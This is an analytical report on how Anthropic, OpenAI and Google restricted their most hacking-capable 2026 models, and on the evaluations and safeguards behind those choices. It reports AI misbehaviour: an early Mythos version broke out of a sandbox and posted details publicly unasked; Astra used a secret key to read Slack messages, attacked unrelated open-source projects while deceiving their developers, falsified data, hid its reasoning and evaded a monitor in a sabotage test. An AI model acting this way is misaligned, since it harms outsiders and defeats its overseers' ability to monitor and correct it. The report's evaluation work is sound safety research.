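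A small model can be riskier to publish than a large one because more people can run it. Suppose 1,000 groups can run a large model, which raises each group's chance of carrying out some attack from 1% to 5%. That adds 40 expected attacks. If 100,000 people can run a small model that raises each person's chance from 1% to only 2%, it adds 1,000. These numbers are invented, and hardly anyone who downloads a model wants to attack anything, but a developer that looks only at its most capable model would miss the risk from the small one.

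Retraining can change how dangerous a model is without changing its size. OpenAI found this when gpt-oss went from refusing every question about biological threats to beating the experts' baseline. Testing what each model can do after hostile retraining therefore gives much better evidence of its danger than its parameter count does. Such tests are expensive, and Wallace and colleagues tested only the larger gpt-oss model because it was the more capable of the two. That was reasonable while the larger model remained below the High threshold. But they expect that even small open models may reach that threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer whose largest model had crossed it would need to test the smaller ones separately before publishing them.

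## Why did Anthropic restrict Claude Mythos Preview?

A company that hosts its models can choose who uses them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, which they could use to find and fix security flaws in software. It also published a system card of more than 200 pages, its first for a model that it wasn't making generally available.

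### From training to the announcement

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. Staff had usually started using a new model as soon as a snapshot seemed ready, but Anthropic kept the first usable version of this one out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it. The testers ran about a dozen checks at once. In one, they replayed a week of real requests from staff. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The testers found no evidence that the model consistently pursued harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic opened it to staff on 24 February.

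The review missed the worst problems. Anthropic went on to record a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it let staff use them. It later concluded that the 24-hour limit had led testers to focus on blatant failures, and that they had not tested the model enough in long working sessions, where the rarer failures appeared.

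After changing the training, Anthropic saw no misbehaviour in the final version as severe as in earlier ones. It called the final version its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment, because a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong and people tend to supervise it less closely. Anthropic judged this risk manageable and did not give it as the reason for the restriction, but it told partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to undo.

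### The cybersecurity evidence

Anthropic attributed the restriction "largely" to the model's hacking skills. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something the software should not allow.

Some of Anthropic's tests were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's hacking skills well. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the company gave the model 35 of the 40 puzzles ten times each, and it solved all of them every time. CyberGym was a more informative test, in which a model gets a general description of a known flaw in a real program and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83% on 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

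Anthropic also built a test from an old version of the Firefox browser. It gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, with five attempts at each, and asked it to write an exploit. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts are limited evidence of the range of its skill. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. The test also left out some of Firefox's defences, including the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a success was not a complete attack on a user.

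The model had also found previously unknown flaws in software that people were using. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the partner programme, reported thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

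Outsiders could examine the flaws that developers had already fixed, but these were a small part of the total. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of a document describing the flaw. When Anthropic releases the document after a fix, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the details in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash how serious the flaw is.

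The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

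Three successes in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic gave its partners this newer checkpoint. The institute's first results therefore probably understated what the partners' model could do.

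Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one. In April, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure this ability. On ExploitBench, which came out later, Mythos Preview gained full control of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser using 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did this even once under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, another new test, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. These results support the decision to restrict the model, but Anthropic did not have them at the time.

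### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." That policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic assessed the model against the four risks the policy covers.

| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion | Part of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, with safeguards | The model might save even experts a lot of time, so Anthropic applied stronger filters |
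| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low even on general release, with substantial uncertainty | In a planning trial, neither biologists using the model nor the model alone produced a plan without critical flaws |
| Misaligned models | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Tests found no consistent harmful goals, but early versions had taken reckless actions |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Staff reported about a fourfold gain in productivity, which Anthropic thought would less than double the pace of progress |

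The conclusion about automated research was the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.86 to 4.3 times their earlier rate, depending on where the company placed the change in the trend. If AI had doubled the pace of progress, the model might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that human researchers had made the advances behind the speedup, without much help from AI. It considered this its most direct evidence but did not publish the details because they would reveal its research, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

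None of these conclusions required Anthropic to withhold the model. The company had recognised a danger that its policy left out and, to its credit, was more cautious than its rules required. This shows that a framework can set a minimum standard rather than fully describe how a company decides.

But because the decision was outside the policy, Anthropic had no published rule for how good at hacking a model had to be before it was restricted, and Anthropic could release a similar model in future without breaking the policy. Anthropic said it needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before it could end the restriction, but did not say how well they had to work.

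### Who got access

Anthropic named the partner programme Project Glasswing. Seven of its 11 launch partners were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not name them in the announcement.

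Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as scanning their own code or testing their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic used classifiers to monitor partners for misuse, but not to block requests. A defender testing a system often has to do what an attacker would do, so blocking could have stopped much of the work the programme was for. Without blocking, the programme depended heavily on Anthropic choosing trustworthy partners and on those partners controlling their own accounts.

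Anthropic explained its choices more fully when it added about 150 organisations on 2 June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners were based in more than 15 countries, included organisations in power, water and healthcare, and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

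This gives a reasonable idea of what Anthropic was looking for, but the announcement doesn't list the new partners or give the individual estimates. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a reading list, includes an article by Curi and Sabin about the US National Security Agency, headlined "NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos despite Blacklist".

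### Publicity and computing capacity

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. As with GPT-2, calling the model dangerous also advertised its abilities. To test this, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI also suggested that some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

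Most of the benchmarks measured how well Mythos Preview wrote exploits, and the evidence that it was much better at finding flaws was weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of free use, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

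The thousands of flaws Anthropic announced are weaker evidence of a leap in capability than the exploit tests. Anthropic may well have welcomed the publicity, but it had a real reason for caution. The AI Security Institute's results did not depend on Anthropic's own testing.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. It did not give this reason in April, but Mythos Preview's high price makes it plausible. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it charged less than half as much per token as it had for Mythos Preview, and it still limited use on subscription plans because it expected very high demand.

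The June launch also provides some evidence against a shortage of computing power as the explanation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model and cost the same, so a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5. The risk of misuse explains the difference, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. A shortage could still have been a reason in April, when Anthropic had only the more expensive Mythos Preview to offer.

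### Unequal access for defenders

Restricting the model also kept it from many people who would have used it for defence. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use it to protect their own products, but a hospital or a volunteer software project outside the programme could not. In June, when it had announced access for about 200 organisations, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

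Defenders outside the programme could still benefit when a partner fixed software they also used. Anthropic's technical post of 7 April, which *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) excerpts, advised them to start with models already on sale. One of those models, Opus 4.6, had found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic looked, though it was much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

This answers only part of the objection, because writing exploits is useful to defenders too. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and helps show how urgent it is. Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. These would have especially helped small teams with little time to check reports, and such teams were the least likely to get access.

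### Was the risk discussion late?

Critics also argued that Anthropic broke its own policy by publishing its risk analysis too late. The version in force for most of this period required Anthropic to publish one when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April, the same day as the system card. But the update mentions an earlier release to "a small set of external customers", and many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

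The policy did not define public deployment, so the critics have a reasonable but inconclusive case. If giving the model to a few customers counted as public deployment, the discussion was weeks late. Anthropic could reply that such limited access isn't public, but access after 7 April was also limited, so the rule would not have required a discussion in April either. Yet Anthropic cited the rule in the system card when it explained its assessment. It may have written that part of the card when it still expected a general release.

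It is even less clear whether the policy's 30-day rule for internal models applied. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days by 7 April, but the rule took effect only if Anthropic decided that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, and it set no deadline for that decision. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could support either conclusion. In any case, organisations responsible for some of the world's most widely used software had access to the model before the public could read the risk analysis.

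### Fable 5 and wider access

In April, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before using them on a model as capable as Mythos Preview. On 2 June, it wrote that it had not built the safeguards needed for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later, and nine weeks after announcing the restriction on Mythos Preview, it put Fable 5 on general sale and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

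Anthropic changed its mind that week but did not cite a test result as the reason. It may have done so because it lowered its standard for precision. On 2 June it had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. For instance, most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, went to the weaker Opus 4.8.

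The main safeguards were classifiers to detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry misuse, as well as attempts to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

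The US government's order of 12 June took both new models offline. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic's evidence, the safeguards had a gap, but it had not exposed the abilities that led to the April restriction.

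Access to Mythos 5 widened more slowly. Anthropic had no clear timeline for expanding it when Fable 5 launched, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). After the June order, Mythos 5 returned first to a group of government-approved US organisations.

In August, Anthropic began offering some of the model's abilities without giving users direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5 scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask the model to write an exploit. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access that security teams could apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

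Anthropic still restricts the version with the fewest safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which costs less than a third of Mythos Preview's original price. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

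## How did OpenAI and Google stage their strongest models of 2026?

OpenAI and Google faced the same problem as Anthropic in 2026, because their models had also become very good at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserved its most advanced cybersecurity functions for approved users. Google withheld all of Gemini 4 Argon from the public for 13 days.

### GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.6

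In April, the same month Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its flagship model adapted for defensive security work. It offered the model to security workers whose identity it had verified. OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme at the same time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. OpenAI's restriction was milder than Anthropic's because it covered a specialised variant and not OpenAI's best general model.

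OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and limited access to vetted partners at the US government's request. Two weeks earlier, the government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, and Anthropic then switched off two products. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but Anthropic's experience gave it good reason to agree.

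OpenAI's rules don't explain the limit. OpenAI rated Sol's hacking ability High, one level below Critical, and its framework allows it to release a High model to everyone if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also limited the whole family, which a concern about the strongest model alone would not require. Its safeguards did distinguish between the three models, as it first used activation classifiers on Sol and Terra. These classifiers look for signs of harmful output in a model's internal calculations.

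The limit had probably ended by 1 September, when OpenAI contrasted Sol's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in normal production use. This suggests that ordinary customers had Sol by then, although OpenAI could have meant its partners' use.

### Astra's four weeks under suspicion

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day. Under its framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, so the conclusion affected OpenAI's staff before it affected any customer. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and began monitoring all of its work as an agent, including in training and tests. (An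 agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.)

Some of the delay came from an earlier pause in training. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the delay the Critical finding caused. They also have no public release date to measure the delay against, because in August OpenAI had described Astra only as an upcoming model.

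OpenAI also began requiring each new version of Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone could use it internally. Versions that passed then went through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available as a coding agent. Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview in February had a similar purpose.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, having previously said only that it could not rule this out. Two days later it released the model and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains most of the evidence. Outside experts who weren't already working with OpenAI could examine only the short announcement before the public could use the model.

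On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology and gave them the safeguards it had built for the corresponding GPT-5.6 models.

### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

OpenAI distrusted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and cites one task as an example of why. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 that the old software also contained and used it to take control. On OpenAI's replacement test of newer flaws, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

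Other tests compared the two models more directly. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in as an outside tester, ran the last two tests in the table.

| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, with four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
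| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence closest to OpenAI's definition of Critical came from its long expert-led tests on a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, asked it to break into each, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

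Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to exploit a previously unknown flaw and gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and did not name the products.

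These results are impressive, but they cover only two targets, and the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems or a new kind of complete attack. In Irregular's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

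The two sets of results can both be right. Irregular may have used better-defended targets, or given the model less time and fewer assistants. Calling Astra Critical was a cautious reading of mixed evidence, and it forced OpenAI to delay work and spend more on monitoring. A company that wanted to avoid the delay and expense could have used Irregular's results to argue for a rating of High.

OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons. Astra scored above the company's guideline on three of the four tests at that level, but two of these may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid mistaking caution for ignorance. On one set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the guideline of 80%. Astra scored below the guideline on all four tests for Critical biological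 ability, though OpenAI set those guidelines partly from a survey of 14 experts and calls them preliminary. OpenAI judged Astra to be below High for AI self-improvement.

### What the public could not use

OpenAI gave the public and approved defenders the same model, Astra, but blocked different requests for each group. The version for approved users is called Daybreak Blue, after Daybreak access, another name for Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed several kinds of security work under each set of rules.

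| Kind of request | Standard Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack on a system with permission | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue also let Astra complete every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and patching flaws. Some limits remained, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests even with Daybreak Blue. Anthropic, by contrast, had monitored its Mythos Preview partners but did not block their requests. OpenAI's approach limits the damage if someone steals an approved account, but a defender with an unusual task is more likely to get a refusal.

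A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and other defenders were to get access in phases. Organisations could apply for their teams, and individuals could verify their identity and ask for access. Individuals also had to turn on stronger account security, or their accounts would stay on the standard rules. OpenAI said it wanted to allow more advanced work over time, supported by more precise safeguards, better verification and closer monitoring, but it did not attach a date or a test score to these aims.

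The standard version had several safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and to be stricter with accounts that looked risky. A fast classifier checked each conversation for dangerous subjects and passed suspicious conversations to a slower model, which could block the answer. Another monitor looked for misaligned behaviour by Astra itself, such as deleting data without permission, and could pause the work. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra can take a harmful action before this monitor intervenes, because the two run in parallel.

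On a set of disguised harmful requests about hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the set from prompts designed to fool its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking system that was not used in Astra's training, so the model had not simply memorised those. The figures also leave out the classifiers, which would have stopped some of the requests that Astra answered.

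OpenAI used at least 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. The search found new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies then looked for universal jailbreaks that would not make the model much less capable. Although they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary attacker can't, they found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

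OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would interrupt them more often than it ultimately wanted, including in work unrelated to security. The interruptions affected everyone who used Astra, whereas Anthropic's restriction in April had affected the people who could not use Mythos Preview at all.

### The risks OpenAI said remained

OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the day of release, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra wrote out less of its reasoning before answering and left out incriminating details more often.

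Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models ordinary test questions along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, while Astra reached 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

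Answering that question took only memory, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could work through a hard problem while writing about something unrelated. A monitor should therefore still be able to catch misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning. This is less reassuring the more Astra can do without writing anything down, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

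In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems while doing a normal coding job, and to hide it. A sensitive monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. The monitor OpenAI actually used was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that calls the security team. Because OpenAI had ordered the sabotage, the experiment measured Astra's ability to carry it out, not whether it would choose to.

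OpenAI released Astra anyway because it thought the model was less likely to misbehave in the first place. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

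Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so the comparison may make Astra look better than it is. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had written down such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this filter misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Astra had become less likely to write things down, so the loss of monitorability weakens the evidence that OpenAI used to justify accepting that loss.

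OpenAI said it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not specify the limit.

### What outside testers found

In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra never attacked the fake targets. The AI Security Institute found worse behaviour when it gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything outside the model was simulated.

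In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked open-source software unrelated to the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the software's developers and sometimes made useful contributions first to win their trust. When the institute made the instructions rule out internet access more clearly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission before such actions, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies.

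Astra also often suspected that the situation was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified the details that revealed this. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are simulated, and the institute was running more experiments to find out whether it does. The institute warned that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated, so real systems aren't reliably safe from a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated.

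Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo thought that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model had shown awareness of being tested in about half of samples at its highest reasoning setting.

SecureBio tested the biological safeguards and found that they refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports OpenAI's claim that the safeguards had improved. But they also blocked legitimate users more often, allowing 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

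OpenAI's leadership, not any of these groups, decided whether the company could release Astra. It used an internal report on the safeguards that was more detailed than the public one.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Infosecurity Magazine reported in the headline of its article on GPT-5.4-Cyber that Google favoured general-purpose models over specialised security models. By July, however, Google had its own security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and was limiting who could use it. Two Google security leaders, Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn, said that limiting access would give defenders "a head start" and reduce the risk of wider misuse (Quartz, 2026). Google released the general-purpose Gemini 3.6 Flash to the public on the same day.

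Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September, after OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical but before it released the model. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) described the program as limited access for governments and trusted partners. Google gave priority to national cyber authorities, operators of essential services such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. The program already had more than 650 partners, who began with a newer special model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, working with CodeMender, a Google agent that finds flaws and writes fixes. Other Google Cloud customers could use CodeMender only with publicly available models.

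According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A partner may let only its internal security staff use the special models, must keep track of what those staff do, and can't share or resell access. The partner may use the models for tasks that could also help an attacker, such as simulating an attack or taking malicious software apart, but only for defence or academic research. Not every partner gets the special models, so the figure of 650 overstates how many organisations had them.

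### Argon's thirteen days

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and gave it only to vetted defenders in Fairwind. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as writing that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access, a day after signing a White House accord on AI risks. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

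"Guardrail-free" means that the model refused less, but defenders still couldn't use it however they liked. Google relied on its checks and contracts to control these partners, much as Anthropic had with Glasswing. OpenAI's model for Daybreak Blue users, by contrast, still refused the most dangerous requests.

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached its critical levels for biological weapons and for cyberattacks. Argon succeeded in all 12 simulated attacks. If these were typical of similar attacks, its true success rate could be as low as about 74%, which is still high. Only failures on harder tests could have shown that Argon fell short of the threshold. In biology, some doubt remains after any strong score because developers can test only safer stand-ins for making a weapon.

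Google could not argue that Argon lacked the dangerous abilities, so it argued that its safeguards were sufficient. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safety training, checks while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and trusted access through Fairwind. For both cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm, Google assessed how much dangerous material the safeguards covered and how well they resisted jailbreaks. It also used independent testers. Google found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, though AI had taken over some parts of the work.

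OpenAI made the same kind of argument for Astra. It can be sound, but it depends on the safeguards working against attackers who have months to try, while the testers had much less time. Google can reduce this problem by updating the safeguards after launch.

Google made Argon available to everyone on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu's second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed developers, businesses, scientists and consumers among the model's users. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained the company's approach to safety on the same day.

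Several things could have changed in between. Google had said it would gather feedback from testers before a wide release, so it may have fixed problems that partners reported. The government may have finished its own tests. Google's framework also lets it skip a full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, so it may have given Argon to defenders while its staff were still completing the case for releasing it to everyone else. The general assessment and the October date of the safety report fit this last explanation but don't prove it.

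There was little doubt that Google would release the model widely, since the first *Gemini 4 Argon* post (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) had already described it on 30 September as "rolling out soon". A company can make such a promise and still intend to break it if testers find something serious, but Google asked for feedback without saying what feedback would make it wait. OpenAI had also left this unsaid with GPT-2.

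A head start for defenders better explains why Google waited at all than why it waited 13 days. Flynn wrote in September that fixing flaws by hand can take weeks, and that Google's tools could produce a tested fix in minutes. At those speeds, 13 days would help a partner that lets CodeMender repair its software, but not one that still does most of the work by hand. Defenders kept some advantage after 13 October, because Google designed the public version to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks.

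Commercial reasons would also fit the dates. Argon was meant for programming and office work as much as for security, and OpenAI had already been selling Astra for almost four weeks when Google announced Argon. Each extra week of restricting Argon would have left programming and office customers to Google's rivals.

### Carbon, Neon and the launches compared

Google restricted access again within weeks. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the overall ranking of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scoring nine points above Argon while only selected users could try it. Google then returned to the method it had used for its Flash models, with one version for the public and another for security work. It released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November with a separate cyber variant.

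The table compares these launches with Anthropic's. A blank cell means the detail is in neither the company statements nor the news reports discussed here.

| Model | What the company restricted | Trigger | Who got access | Length of restriction | Stated condition for widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The whole model | Hacking ability | Glasswing partners, about 200 organisations by June | Nine weeks until Fable 5, a model with more safeguards, went on general sale | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs |
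| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | The cyber variant | | Verified security workers | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (June) | The whole family | US government request | Vetted partners | | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Advanced cybersecurity functions | Critical rating for cybersecurity | A small group of testers, then approved defenders | | More precise safeguards, with stronger verification and monitoring |
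| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (September) | The whole model | Risk that attackers would use the same abilities | Fairwind partners | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | The whole model | Risk of misuse by hackers | Vetted Fairwind defenders and the US government | 13 days | Feedback from testers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October) | The whole model | | Selected users | | |
| Gemini 4 Neon (November) | The cyber variant | | | | |

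## Does holding a model back reduce harm?

Withholding a model can reduce harm by slowing attackers who can't get roughly the same ability from another model. It can also give defenders time to repair their systems before those attackers catch up. Withholding doesn't slow attackers who already have a comparable model, and if defenders don't use the time, much of the harm will only be delayed.

Anthropic made this argument for Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, it wrote that many companies would soon have equally capable models, and that its partner programme gave the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage" in the meantime.

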